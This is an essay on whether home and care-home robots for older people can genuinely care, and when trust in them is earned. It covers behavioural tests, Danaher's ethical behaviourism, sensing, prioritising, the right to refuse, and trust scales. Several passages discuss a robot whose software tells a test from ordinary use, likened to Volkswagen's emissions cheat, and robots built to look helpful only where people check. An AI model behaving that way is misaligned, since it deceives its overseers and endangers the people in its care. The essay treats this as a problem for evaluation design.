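A behaviour is evidence of caring only if it is rare among agents that don't care. A close fit with the situation can help make it rare. A robot can say "I care about you" at any time, but an offer to warm up someone's soup makes sense only when the soup has gone cold. A maker can prepare responses to the situations it foresees, but a robot that has only those will lack suitable responses to others. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot might be able to tutor a child yet not recognise that the child is choking on a toy. We would take it for granted that a human tutor could recognise this.

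A reply that suited what the woman had just said used to be fairly good evidence that something was keeping track of her. It is much weaker evidence now that language models can easily produce such replies. It is still harder to make the robot's actions suit what is happening in the room.

Behaviour is also better evidence of caring when it involves giving something up. A nurse who goes back to a patient at the end of a night shift gives up rest she badly wants. A robot doesn't get tired, so staying up all night with someone shows very little. But it can give up progress towards another goal, such as charging its battery or keeping a conversation going. If a company rewards its companion robot for conversation, and the robot still ends a chat early so that a woman can ring her daughter, that is fairly good evidence. It is weaker evidence if the company told the robot to rank phone calls above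 chat, because then the company, rather than the robot, chose to give up the conversation.

Some pretended care is exposed only over time. The essay *Can you care without feeling?* describes a language model that misread a table of figures, as it had before, and gave the same breezy apology when corrected. The essay suggests that care may not require empathy, and that it may be enough to recognise what matters to someone, remember their corrections and behave differently afterwards. In Byford and Malle's podcast *37. Social robots with Bertram Malle* (2019), Malle similarly says that robots will have to improve in response to criticism, as people do.

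But keeping track of someone takes more than a good memory. A reader of the essay replied that people also need to drop outdated memories of one another's preferences. A robot that keeps offering leek soup because the woman liked it two years ago has remembered her preference but hasn't noticed that she now leaves the soup.

Finally, how an agent behaves when nobody is checking is evidence of whether it cares. We trust the nurse more if we learn that she was just as careful on a night when no one would have noticed a lapse. A robot's maker can often read a log of everything it does, so for a robot it matters more whether its software can tell a test from ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test and cut pollution while it lasted. A care home that tests its robots only on inspection mornings could be deceived in the same way.

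### Changing the need and keeping the cue

Testers can tell whether a robot is responding to a cue or to a need by keeping the cue the same and changing whether the person needs anything.

Suppose the testers leave a full plate on her table at two o'clock on twenty ordinary days. On ten of them, she has not eaten. On the other ten, she has had lunch with a neighbour and mentioned it as she came in. A robot that responds only to the full plate will offer to warm the soup on all twenty days. One that tracks her welfare will offer on most of the first ten days and usually not on the rest. The testers have to compare the two sets of days, because if they counted only the days when she had missed lunch, a robot that offered soup every afternoon would get a perfect score.

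They can also keep the need and remove the cue. The woman scrapes her lunch into the bin and puts the clean plate back on the table. A robot that only checks the plate will conclude that she has eaten. For the test to be fair, the robot must be able to detect some other clue, such as the sound of the bin or a remark about her stomach, since even a devoted daughter would miss an uneaten lunch without one.

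The same design works for speech. If the woman says "I'm fine" in the same tone every day, a robot that goes only by her words can't tell her bad days from her good ones. Testers could then give the robot a competing task on half the days, and vary how much that task is worth, to see whether her lunch still comes first.

It would be sensible to keep some of these situations secret from the makers, who will soon start designing robots to pass any published test. The philosopher Henry Shevlin raised this worry about behavioural tests for whether a machine deserves moral consideration, pointing out that an engineer could build a system that passes the test and does little else. Danaher, in *What Matters for Moral Status*, accepts the danger but replies that it affects every test of a mental capacity. People can beat a traditional lie detector by controlling their breathing and clenching their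 muscles, and beat brain scans by directing their attention. He recommends updating the tests and demanding varied evidence. This is reasonable advice, but an observer who knows that makers have seen the lunch test still can't rely on the 75% in the table. She should use the last row until she has a new test.

### Ethical behaviourism

John Danaher's ethical behaviourism starts from a different question, whether people owe anything to robots. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, he argues that if a robot consistently behaves much like a being with moral status, we should grant it the same status. A being has moral status if there are moral limits on how we may treat it.

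Ethical behaviourism is a claim about what counts as evidence of moral status. Danaher allows that consciousness may be what gives people and animals that status. But he argues that we can only infer another being's consciousness from what we observe of it, so its behaviour has to be sufficient evidence. He applies this to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that looks and acts just like a person but experiences nothing. He says we should treat it as we treat anyone else, because nothing we could find out would outweigh its behaviour.

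Danaher also demands consistency. Suppose someone thinks she shouldn't kick dogs because they yelp and shrink away. If a robot reacts the same way when kicked, she must either extend the protection to the robot or reconsider whether that behaviour was a good reason to protect dogs.

Danaher thinks robots can still deceive people, but that their further behaviour exposes the deception. If a friend limps into your office complaining about a sore leg, you might suspect him of pretending. You would have good grounds for disbelieving him if you saw him sprinting down the street the next day and learned that he never mentioned the leg to anybody else, but not if he limped everywhere and complained to everyone. This check relies on two of the features that make caring hard to fake, since you learn how the friend behaves over time and when he isn't performing for you.

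Danaher has applied the same approach to friendship. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* argues that robots could plausibly be friends even in the demanding sense philosophers take from Aristotle. An earlier post for the IEET, a technology think tank, lists shared values and interests among the usual conditions for such a friendship. Caring requires less, since a nurse can care about a patient who has nothing in common with her and doesn't care about her in return.

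In his reply to Shevlin, Danaher says that his approach works for many relationships and that only the relevant behaviour changes. For caring, that would presumably be attending, prioritising and helping. The consistency check still applies. The claim is still only that we find out who cares from their conduct, so an ethical behaviourist can agree with Helm that caring involves emotion.

But Danaher's treatment of doubtful cases does not apply to caring. He notes that when philosophers are unsure whether a being has moral status, they usually prefer to include it, because wrongly excluding a deserving being is worse than wrongly including an undeserving one. With caring, the false positive is mostly the worse mistake. The woman loses little if her family wrongly deny that the robot cares about her, as long as it goes on helping, but her daughter may stop ringing at lunchtime if they wrongly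 decide that it does care. So a standard low enough for deciding whether we may kick a robot could be much too low for deciding whether we can leave someone in its charge.

### A perfect actor

The University of Oxford's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* argues against Danaher by comparing AI systems to actors, who can weep convincingly every night without being sad. It accepts that we rely on performances to judge whether other people's feelings are genuine. But we discount an actor's performance because we know he is an actor, and the paper argues that we should likewise discount an AI system's performance because we know how the system works.

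Danaher can reply that we know most actors are acting because of other things we have observed, such as the stage, the tickets and the cast having a drink afterwards. An actor who never leaves the role is a harder case. Danaher would say that we have no grounds for calling it a role. His critics will answer that there is still a fact about what the actor feels, whether or not anyone can discover it. They seem to be right, but Danaher's view doesn't require him to deny this.

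The objection is weaker if caring means reliably tracking someone's welfare. A family might hire an actor to play their mother's devoted nurse. If for ten years he gives her the right pills, gets up when she calls in the night, and turns down better parts to stay, it would be odd to say he was only pretending to look after her, even if he feels nothing for her. The Oxford essay mentions philosophers who argue similarly about friendship, such as Munn and Weijers, who hold that it requires positive intentions but not sentiment.

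Even on the narrow meaning of caring, ten years of excellent care can't rule out that the actor might leave the day the money stops, because the family paid him throughout. To learn more, they would have to see what he did when his pay was late. For a robot, the comparable test is what it does after an overnight update changes its goals.

### The robot dog

Another objection is that the same behaviour can have different causes. In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Jilles Smids (2020) argues that when we infer a mind from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation of that behaviour. If someone kicks a dog and it yelps and runs away, the best explanation is that it is in pain. If a robot dog does the same, it might be in pain, but a better explanation is that its designers made it simulate pain. Nobody currently knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and adding pain would complicate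 the design without improving what the robot does. The robot also lacks the nerves and shared ancestry that support the inference for real dogs. So Smids thinks we should use everything we know, including how a robot came about and what it is made of. He accepts that behaviour alone is enough for judging human beings.

When Michael Hauskeller raised an earlier version of this objection, Danaher replied that evolution shaped human beings too, and that we wouldn't deny moral status to a child because someone had designed its genes. Smids rightly says that this misses the point. He claims only that knowing about a thing's design can leave us with no reason to infer that it has a mind, not that a designed thing could never have one.

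Smids's argument is strong for pain, but it applies less easily to caring in the narrow sense. When a robot yelps, the explanation that its designers made it simulate pain competes with the explanation that it feels pain. But a robot's choices may track her welfare precisely because its designers built it to look after her, so those two explanations don't compete. The worrying alternative is that they made it look helpful in the situations where people would check. That is probably easier to build if there are only a few such situations. As they multiply, the easiest way to pass the checks may be to build a robot that really does keep track of how she is.

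Smids is still right that knowledge of the design should count. The numbers in the last row of the table illustrate this, since the robot behaves exactly as it does in the row above and only the observer's knowledge of its makers has changed.

Danaher accepts that people also use evidence other than behaviour, but thinks it is less reliable because we learn what a brain's structure means only by seeing how the person behaves. Some people with congenital hydrocephalus lack brain structures most of us have, yet behave fairly normally, and we would be wrong to disregard their moral status. This argument is persuasive about brains but less so about robots, because engineers choose what to reward and can record it. A company's records might show that it rewards its companion for long conversations, and the woman's daughter could learn this without watching the robot.

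Danaher might count such records as behaviour, since his use of the word includes brain activity. But then judging by behaviour would mean using all the observable evidence, which is close to what Smids recommends. People would still need to watch the robot as well as check the records, because a system that learns from rewards can learn something other than what its makers intended.

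## How a robot attends, prioritises and helps

To pass the lunch test honestly, a robot would have to notice the uneaten meal, weigh it against everything else going on in the flat, and do something useful about it. Robots in homes and care settings can now sense a good deal and talk fluently about it, but most can do little with their hands.

### Attending

A robot's attention begins with its sensors. A camera can show a full plate, and a depth camera, which also measures distance, can show whether somebody is sitting in a chair or lying on the floor. Microphones pick up speech and coughing, and sensors on a bed or door show whether somebody got up that morning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), the Stretch 4 in New Hampshire combines its own cameras with sensors around the home to work out where it is and who is in the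 room. But homes are hard places for this equipment. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) calls them "extreme" environments because they are cluttered and noisy, the light keeps changing, and there is seldom anyone around who can fix a fault.

If the woman's plate is still full, she may be hungry, or she may have eaten with her neighbour. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, treat hunger and tiredness as part of a hidden state, which the robot can't observe and has to guess from what it sees and what she has done before.

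A robot can better guess what help a person needs if it has a memory of her habits. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns one person's breakfast routine at a desk. Once a second, a vision-language model receives the last few frames of video and a written memory of the routine, then either names a task for the robot or chooses no action. An empty bowl could mean that the robot should bring cereal or clear the bowl away. To help the model tell which, the memory lists the phases of the routine, the help that suits each phase, and the events that lead from one phase to the next, such as picking up a spoon. At the end of each day, the model reviews the video and revises the memory, adding help that the robot could have given but didn't.

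Over five days, the delay before the system chose the right task fell from about five seconds to about one. Systems without a memory stayed cautious and missed many chances to help. When the researchers switched to a different routine, in which the user took vitamins instead of eating cereal, the system recovered after one revision of its memory. But the system with a memory was also more likely than the cautious ones to act when nobody needed help. The researchers scored its predictions on recorded videos of a fairly regular routine, and an 82-year-old's afternoons may be different.

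When the robot is unsure what someone needs, it can ask, but the people whose needs are hardest to guess are often the hardest to question. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that speech recognition still does poorly with older people in noisy homes, especially if they speak hesitantly or in a monotone. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) describes a trial of a therapy robot with five people who had dementia. The participants enjoyed it, but it frequently failed to understand them. Simple questions help, so the Stretch 4 asks Brian Marquis whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no.

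Faces can mislead a robot as well. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) describes an android that older people considered a good listener, although it occasionally spoiled the rapport by responding with the wrong emotion. Illness makes such mistakes more likely. Parkinson's disease, for example, can stiffen a person's face, so a robot that relies on expressions could mistake a contented man for a sad one.

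Other robots have missed a need that someone stated aloud. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviews 18 studies of humanoid robots in care homes. In one, a resident told a robot he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong dose of medicine, and the robot dismissed his worry. Another resident began to talk about traumatic memories that a song had brought back, and the robot kept playing music that made her sad. The studies date from 2006 to 2022, and a robot with a current language model would probably give the man a kinder answer, but he would still need somebody to check the dose.

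A robot that is quick to suspect trouble makes the opposite mistake of raising false alarms. If it checks for a fall 50 times a day and wrongly reports one in 2% of its checks, it raises one false alarm a day. If the woman falls twice a year, her daughter will get about 180 false alarms for every real one, and she will probably stop running to the phone. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want developers to measure false alarms per day as well as accuracy, and they warn that staff may switch off a system that disrupts their work.

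A robot with better sensing also watches people more closely. In one project reviewed in *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023), older people were reluctant to use robots that would keep them under surveillance and preferred a robot servant to one that monitored their health. Privacy seems to come up less once people are living with a robot. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies in real homes and found that privacy concerns were a barrier in seven and poor performance in 23. Privacy may come up less in these studies partly because people who mind being watched don't volunteer to live with a robot.

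Engineers can make monitoring less intrusive. The robot can analyse video itself and send out only a short notice, such as "possible fall", and a simple detector can recognise breaking glass without transcribing speech. These measures protect the woman's privacy from strangers, but her daughter may still hear about every lunch she skips.

### Prioritising

Suppose that by two o'clock the woman has spilled water on the kitchen floor, her lunch is still on the table, and the company that supplies the robot would like it to keep her talking. A simple way for the robot to rank these is to multiply the probability of harm by its severity, as employers often do when they assess risks at work. The numbers below are invented.

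| What the robot could deal with | Chance of harm | Severity | Score for her | Score after the company adds its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water on the floor, which could cause a fall | 5% | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Skipped lunch | 60% | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Longer chat | none | none | 0 | 6 |

If only her needs count, the robot should deal with the water first and then the lunch. A fall is unlikely, but it could put her in hospital. The longer chat scores zero because she has had enough conversation for one day. If she were lonely, talking would be one of her needs and would get its own score.

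Now the company gives the chat a weight of 6. The robot compares 6 with 5 and 3, keeps talking, and leaves the water on the floor. Its sensors and arithmetic work, and it has estimated her risk correctly, but it ranks that risk below the company's wish.

A weight of 4 would do less damage but would be harder to detect. The robot would break off the conversation to deal with the water, which would impress a tester, but then it would go back to chatting and never get to the lunch. A single emergency is therefore a poor test of a robot's priorities, and testers should also check how it handles small needs.

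One remedy is to keep the company's goals out of the ranking and let the robot pursue them only when none of the 82-year-old woman's needs scores above a low threshold. Without a threshold, the robot would never stop attending to her, even to charge its battery, because she is always at a little risk in the kitchen.

Patel and Chernova's model of a helpful robot leaves the deployer out altogether. They assume that the robot gains nothing for itself by completing a task. Its aim is to maximise the value of what the user achieves minus what it costs, which is mostly the user's own effort. To measure how much good the robot does, they compare what happens with what would have happened in its absence:

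net benefit = change in value − change in cost

This improves on multiplying probability by severity, which measures how bad a situation is but not how much the robot can do about it. Suppose the woman has already seen the water, and the robot has no arm to mop with. A warning might cut her risk of falling only from 5% to 4%, a gain of 1. An offer to warm the soup might cut the chance of harm from 60% to 20%, a gain of 2. The robot then does more good by offering to warm the soup, unless it can call someone to mop up the water.

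The comparison also counts help that backfires, for example when a robot puts away something the user still wanted and she has to fetch it again. Researchers have often tested such robots against recordings, or against simulated users who behave the same whatever the robot does. Patel and Chernova instead used a language model to simulate a user who reacts to the robot. Earlier methods did much worse on this test, and some made more work than they saved.

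Any such ranking depends on rough estimates. If the chance of a fall were 2% instead of 5%, the water would score 2 and the lunch would come first. When scores are this close, the order hardly matters, since a capable robot could deal with both in a few minutes. It matters more who decides how severe each harm is. A hospital might rate a broken hip as the worst harm, while the woman might be more afraid of losing control of her own kitchen.

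### Her right to refuse

Suppose a robot with an arm goes to mop up the water with a cloth, and she tells it to leave the floor alone because she would rather do it herself. A designer could subtract, say, 4 points from the score of any task she refuses, but then she could stop only the help that mattered least. Mopping would still score 1, so the robot would mop despite her objection. Warming the soup would score −1, so the robot would obey if she refused that.

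A right to refuse has to remove the refused option from the list, whatever its score. The robot can still tell her that the floor is slippery, offer to bring her the mop, or speak up again if it sees her walking towards the water in her socks, but it can't mop or nag her. The same rule has to apply to the company, so if she says she has talked enough, its weight of 6 no longer counts.

Her refusal is also evidence about what she needs. If she turns down the soup because she had lunch with her neighbour, the 60% chance of harm falls to almost nothing, and her wishes and her welfare no longer conflict.

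*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes a framework by Sorell and Draper that ranks autonomy above every other value in the design of home care robots. Older people and carers in focus groups agreed, except where safety was at risk. That exception is understandable but very broad, since almost anything an 82-year-old does in a kitchen carries some risk. A narrower exception would cover danger to other people and emergencies in which the person can't answer, such as when they are unconscious.

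She may also refuse to be watched. In a study by Kim and colleagues that the same paper reviews, carers and medical staff considered the case of an older person who needed fall detection in the bathroom but asked the robot to stop filming. Medical staff wanted to respect the request at once, out of concern for the person's dignity. Carers thought that observation was part of their duty, even if it meant some loss of dignity. The findings led to software that analyses how a person's joints move without storing the pictures. This is more dignified than a video recording, but the robot is still watching someone who asked it to stop.

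Dementia makes a refusal harder to interpret. Brian Marquis told his interviewer that he can't remember to wash, and that the robot's prompts had almost set him free. Prompting seems to support his independence. If he refused lunch one day because he wrongly believed he had eaten, his approval of the prompts would be a reason for the robot to mention lunch again later, though not to insist.

Respess and colleagues point out that a robot may also have to decide whether to give a patient medicine they have not asked for. They suggest guiding such decisions with the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which weighs the character of whoever is acting, the action itself and its likely results. The system then classes the action as obligatory, permissible or prohibited. One advantage over a single score is that a prohibition can rule out an action completely. But refusing a pill is very different from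 failing to ask for one, and somebody would still have to set how much weight the system gives a refusal.

### Helping

Once the robot has found a need it is allowed to act on, it has to choose how to help, based partly on what the woman can do for herself. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a home robot that considers a user's strength, grip, eyesight and ability to bend or reach, as well as recent habits and preferences. If she can carry a bowl but can't reach the top shelf, such a robot could get the bowl down and leave the rest to her.

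A robot can adjust spoken help in the same way. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), which is about helping people with dementia take their medicines, describes prompts that range from a general reminder to step-by-step guidance. With lunch, the robot might begin by mentioning the time. If she stays in her chair, it could tell her that the soup is cold, then suggest the microwave, and finally take her through the buttons one at a time. If she manages by herself the next day, it should go back to mentioning the time, since always starting with the buttons would treat her as more helpless than she is.

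Many of the people in Respess and colleagues' pilot worried about this. The team is developing its Pepper robot, Sava, for people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking and memory greater than normal ageing brings. The older adults and care partners were most interested in whether the robot would suit them and how good its company would be, and one of them called it an "emotional support robot". The impressions of these 20 people don't show whether Sava could notice or meet anyone's needs.

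People also differ in how they like to be offered help. A participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), a study of the views of dementia carers and professionals, said a robot should know whether someone "likes being told or asked".

Sometimes a robot helps most by calling a person. Ten participants in that study wanted it to alert a carer in some cases when a person with dementia becomes disoriented. They also wanted it to save carers work, so if it can guide a woman back to bed at night, it should let her husband sleep. When a robot can't understand an answer, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that it show the question on a screen and try again before calling someone. The number of messages is a practical problem. *Remindful* (2026) describes a tablet-based reminder system for dementia care that sends alerts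 to family carers. The system delivered 979 reminders to one household in eight weeks, or about 17 a day, and no relative could follow up on every one. Qiu and colleagues found that few studies of care robots with language models report how carers should step in when the system is uncertain.

The last part of helping is to see how the person responds and adjust if necessary. In the care homes that Yuan and colleagues reviewed, humans did most of this. When a robot's wrong answers confused residents, a carer answered their questions herself and switched the robot to playing music, which the residents enjoyed. In another home, staff used to choose the route and pace of a walking group for people with dementia according to how everyone was that day. After a robot joined the group, the staff had to adapt to it because it had a fixed route and could not easily change speed.

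### Physical help in 2025 and 2026

Few of the robots in these studies could mop a floor. Most robots in care homes did little or no physical handling of objects or people as of October 2026, according to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. Language models have changed this less than one might expect. Qiu and colleagues found that developers usually use them for a robot's conversation and leave its control of movement mostly unchanged.

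The Stretch 4 is one of the more capable machines in use. Its gripper can fetch a water bottle and hold it out for a person to drink from through a straw. Brenda Marquis says it has freed her from hours of work a day, though much of its help to her husband is prompting. At the Shenzhen nursing home that Global Times visited, a wheeled humanoid delivers supplies, folds clothes and tidies tables. Neither news report includes a failure rate.

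*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) summarises long-term field tests of a wheeled delivery robot that Schulze and colleagues reported in 2025. The robot carried items and messages through closed doors and in lifts at an elderly-care facility and a university office building. It succeeded in 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 runs at the other. At three deliveries a day, even the higher rate means a failure about every three days, which might be acceptable for clean towels but not for heart medicine.

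Reliability may not have improved much. *Lio* (2020) reports that the Lio care robot completed 85.5% of its daily deliveries without help in early 2020. The two robots' tasks may differ too much for a fair comparison.

Controlled trials give slightly better figures. In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026), a real robot succeeded in 68 of 75 attempts at getting through doorways or fetching supplies. It succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at fetching a water bottle or a torch. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes tests of a four-legged robot in a home, with one user who has limited mobility. He could get it to fetch a snack and a drink at the first attempt, but needed a little time to prepare for most other tasks. He operated the robot himself, so he did the attending and prioritising, and the robot only had to carry out the task. This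 may be the best arrangement for someone who can think clearly but has weak arms.

Engineers have built feeding robots since the 1970s, but only two of the devices listed in *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) are still on sale, and neither is widely used. Newer systems have had short trials in homes. One of them, FEAST, spent five days with two users, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026). The most impressive results come from simulation, where *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) reports success rates of around 95% across feeding, meal preparation, bathing and grooming. These results show that the planning works, but they are much weaker evidence that a robot could safely bathe a real person, who can slip or panic in ways a simulated one can't.

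The woman in the kitchen could therefore expect a good robot of 2026 to talk sensibly about her soup, perhaps bring her some water, and ring her daughter. It could warn her about the spill, but would probably have to leave someone else to clean it up.

### What the three behaviours leave out

Attending, prioritising and helping describe what happens between one robot and one person. Joan Tronto's account of care, which Yuan and colleagues use to organise their review, covers more. She divides care into four phases and assigns a moral quality to each. Attentiveness is recognising that someone has a need. Responsibility is taking on the job of meeting it. Competence is doing the work well, and responsiveness is finding out how the person has received the care and whether they now need something else. (Tronto calls the phase of attentiveness "caring about", but she means noticing a need, which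 is closer to attending.)

Attentiveness corresponds closely to attending, and responsiveness to the part of helping that involves adjusting. The three behaviours do not adequately cover competence. For Tronto, good intentions do not make up for incompetent work. A robot that heats someone's soup until it scalds them has acted to meet a need, and might apologise and adjust, but it has not looked after them.

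Attending, prioritising and helping leave out responsibility. Suppose the robot notices the uneaten lunch, ranks it correctly and calls the daughter, who is in a meeting and doesn't pick up. The robot has acted well, but it is still unclear who must now make sure the woman eats. The daughter may have stopped checking because she thinks the robot does it, while the company may consider its job done once the robot has called. Meacham and Studley were willing to drop responsibility from their account of robot care, but if the robot can't be responsible, a person or an organisation must be.

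Yuan and colleagues found no evidence that any robot in their 18 studies could take responsibility for care alone, and staff often ended up with more of it. Some carers compared a robot to an extra patient with dementia. Staff pushed one heavy robot long distances between residents' rooms and typed what another, Zora, would say during conversations. An activity with Zora took two members of staff, and homes often had only one to spare.

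There were benefits too. A robot that watched over residents at night made carers less tired, and one man was pleased that a robot greeted him by name every day, which he said nobody else at the centre did. His comment suggests that the centre had a problem a cheaper solution could have fixed. The review covers humanoid robots in care homes, and results in private homes are somewhat better. Among the 39 home studies, Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found five in which a robot reduced the burden or stress on carers and two in which it increased the burden.

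The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's phases into a design method called care-centred value-sensitive design. She starts from what she calls a care practice, which *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* explains as the attitudes, actions and interactions through which people in a particular setting put the values of care into effect. Designers first study the setting, the practice, the people involved and the type of robot, then ask whether the robot would strengthen or weaken attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. Van Wynsberghe replaces Tronto's responsiveness with reciprocity to emphasise that the carer and the person receiving care both contribute.

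*When Should We Use Care Robots?* stresses that designers have to understand a care activity, including who does what in it, before they decide what a robot should be able to do. This is useful because a task can have more than one purpose. Suppose a woman's daughter has always rung at noon to remind her to eat. The call is also when the two of them talk, and when the mother asks after her grandchildren and gives her daughter advice. An engineer might see only the reminder, which a robot can give more punctually, but if the robot takes it over, the daughter may ring less. A designer who had studied the practice might have the robot place the call at noon and mention lunch only if nobody answered.

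So far the method has been admired more than used. In 2024, *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reported no known empirical study that had followed it. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* questions the underlying assumption that a moral framework and close attention to context will together settle any conflict of values. The bathroom camera illustrates the difficulty. Attentiveness seems to favour leaving it on, while responsiveness seems to favour turning it off, and carers and medical staff disagreed about it even though they were considering the same bathroom.

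When values conflict like this, designers could at least ask the people who will live with the robot, but they seldom do so thoroughly. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found only one study, of the 39 set in homes, in which the intended users had clearly helped design the robot from the start.

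## When trust in a robot is earned

If the robot in the kitchen notices most missed lunches, the woman's daughter may wonder whether she can stop checking on her mother at midday. If she stops, most people would say she trusts the robot, though some philosophers would say she only relies on it.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance, and many later writers start from that distinction. We can rely on people's habits or on their fear of punishment, but when we trust them we depend on their goodwill towards us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have betrayed their trust.

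Trust and reliance often mix. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as keeping them safe doesn't reduce his profits. A company that rents out companion robots is in much the same position as the shopkeeper.

Baier also thinks of trusting as entrusting. A person leaves something she values in someone else's care and gives them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, however kindly he meant it. An alarm clock has no discretion, but the robot in the kitchen has some, because it can mention the soup, say nothing, or offer to ring the daughter about a stomach ache. The more the robot decides, the more its users need it to have goodwill, or something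 that serves the same purpose.

### Whether a robot can betray anyone

The usual test of trust is whether it can be betrayed, since things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, illustrates such disappointment with a computer that won't start, a broken lift and a dog that tears up the couch. He also borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal action. If they know this, he can let them down but can't betray them, because they never counted on his goodwill.

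A machine can leave someone feeling betrayed even if it has not betrayed them. *Trusting social robots* (Sweeney, 2022) discusses Jonathan Tallant's story of Wiley, a five-year-old whose sister tricks him into thinking his blackboard is communicating with him. Wiley comes to blame and resent the blackboard, but if anyone has betrayed him, it is his sister.

Suppose the woman tells her robot about her stomach ache, and the company sells the information to an advertiser. She would have good reason to feel betrayed, and she might well feel betrayed by the robot, since she confided in it. But people at the company decided to sell the information, so they betrayed her, and the robot was their instrument. If the robot instead fails to notice her lunch because a newspaper covers the plate, it has only disappointed her, and perhaps nobody has betrayed her.

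Kropf (2025), in *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, sides with the philosopher Nguyen, who doubts the distinction between betrayal and disappointment. Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude that we may take even towards some objects. This fits the daughter rather well if she simply stops thinking about lunch, but it leaves open whether she ought to stop.

### The qualities people trust in

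Psychologists have tried to measure what people trust a robot for. Malle and Ullman describe building one such scale in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They began with 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest". Participants judged whether each was closer to trusting an agent to complete a task or to trusting it not to put them at risk. The researchers expected two groups of words but found four, which they called reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. In a further study, participants sorted 32 terms into these four categories, and 51% to 88% of them agreed on where the top terms in each category belonged.

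The first version of the scale, which Ullman and Malle released as *MDMT* (2019), has four words for each quality. People rate a robot on each word from 0 to 7 or tick "Does Not Fit", and the score for each quality is the average of its four ratings.

This version left out goodwill, which is central for Baier. Ullman therefore gave 92 people 41 terms, including "kind" and "looks out for others", and had them sort the terms into two to six groups and name each group. About three-quarters made at least four groups, though fewer would have been less work. A fifth quality emerged, which people most often named "caring". Malle and Ullman call it benevolence. The current version has 20 words, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists in full. The last column below adds examples of what could support each kind of trust in the woman's robot.

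| Quality | Words people rate | Possible evidence in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent | It has responded to missed lunches in the same way for months |
| Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous | It can tell when she has already eaten next door |
| Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity | It accepts her refusal even when the company would gain if it persisted |
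| Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid | It tells her accurately what it records and who can see it |
| Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill | It puts her lunch ahead of a goal that the company rewards |

Attending and helping mostly support trust in the robot's competence, and also in its reliability if it does both consistently. Prioritising can support trust in its benevolence, but only in the narrow sense that its choices depend on what is good for her. Someone who thinks goodwill requires feeling will say that nothing an unfeeling robot does could justify a high score for "has goodwill". None of the three behaviours supports trust in its transparency. A robot could notice every missed lunch, put her meal ahead of other tasks and warm the soup while sending recordings of the kitchen to an advertiser.

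People distinguish five qualities when they sort words, but when they rate an actual robot on the scale, the five ratings tend to rise and fall together. The usual statistical analysis finds only two factors, one for performance and one for morality. A punctual robot might therefore be rated as kind without having done anything kind. Malle and Ullman reply that the ratings can still change separately. In Ullman's final study, information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports that moral trust fell significantly after a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator violated people's trust, while the fall in performance trust was not significant. But technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants, too few to show that performance trust held steady.

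*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the developers tested the scale on written descriptions of robots, so it may not work as well when people meet an actual robot. The scale's documentation is also weak. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) gives the first version 62% and the second 23% on a checklist of good practice in building scales. The second version's score is low partly because many details are in Ullman's dissertation, not in the paper the database reviewed.

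### Earned and unearned trust

The scale measures how trustworthy a robot seems to someone, not whether that person is right. For trust to be earned, the person needs accurate evidence of the qualities she is trusting in. Her trust must also depend on that evidence, so that she would trust the robot less if the evidence turned out to be false.

Suppose a woman has a robot that says "I care about you" at three every afternoon. After a year, she gives it 7 for reliability and 6.5 for benevolence. It has spoken at three every day, so she is right to trust its punctuality. But it hasn't earned her trust in its benevolence, because it would have said the same words if nobody had been there.

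The robot that watches the plate could earn more trust. Suppose a visiting carer's notes show that the woman missed 60 lunches and the robot noticed 54 of them. The daughter then has decent evidence that it notices about 90% of missed lunches, though with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from 80% to 95%. She needs the carer's notes because the robot's log can't list the lunches it failed to notice.

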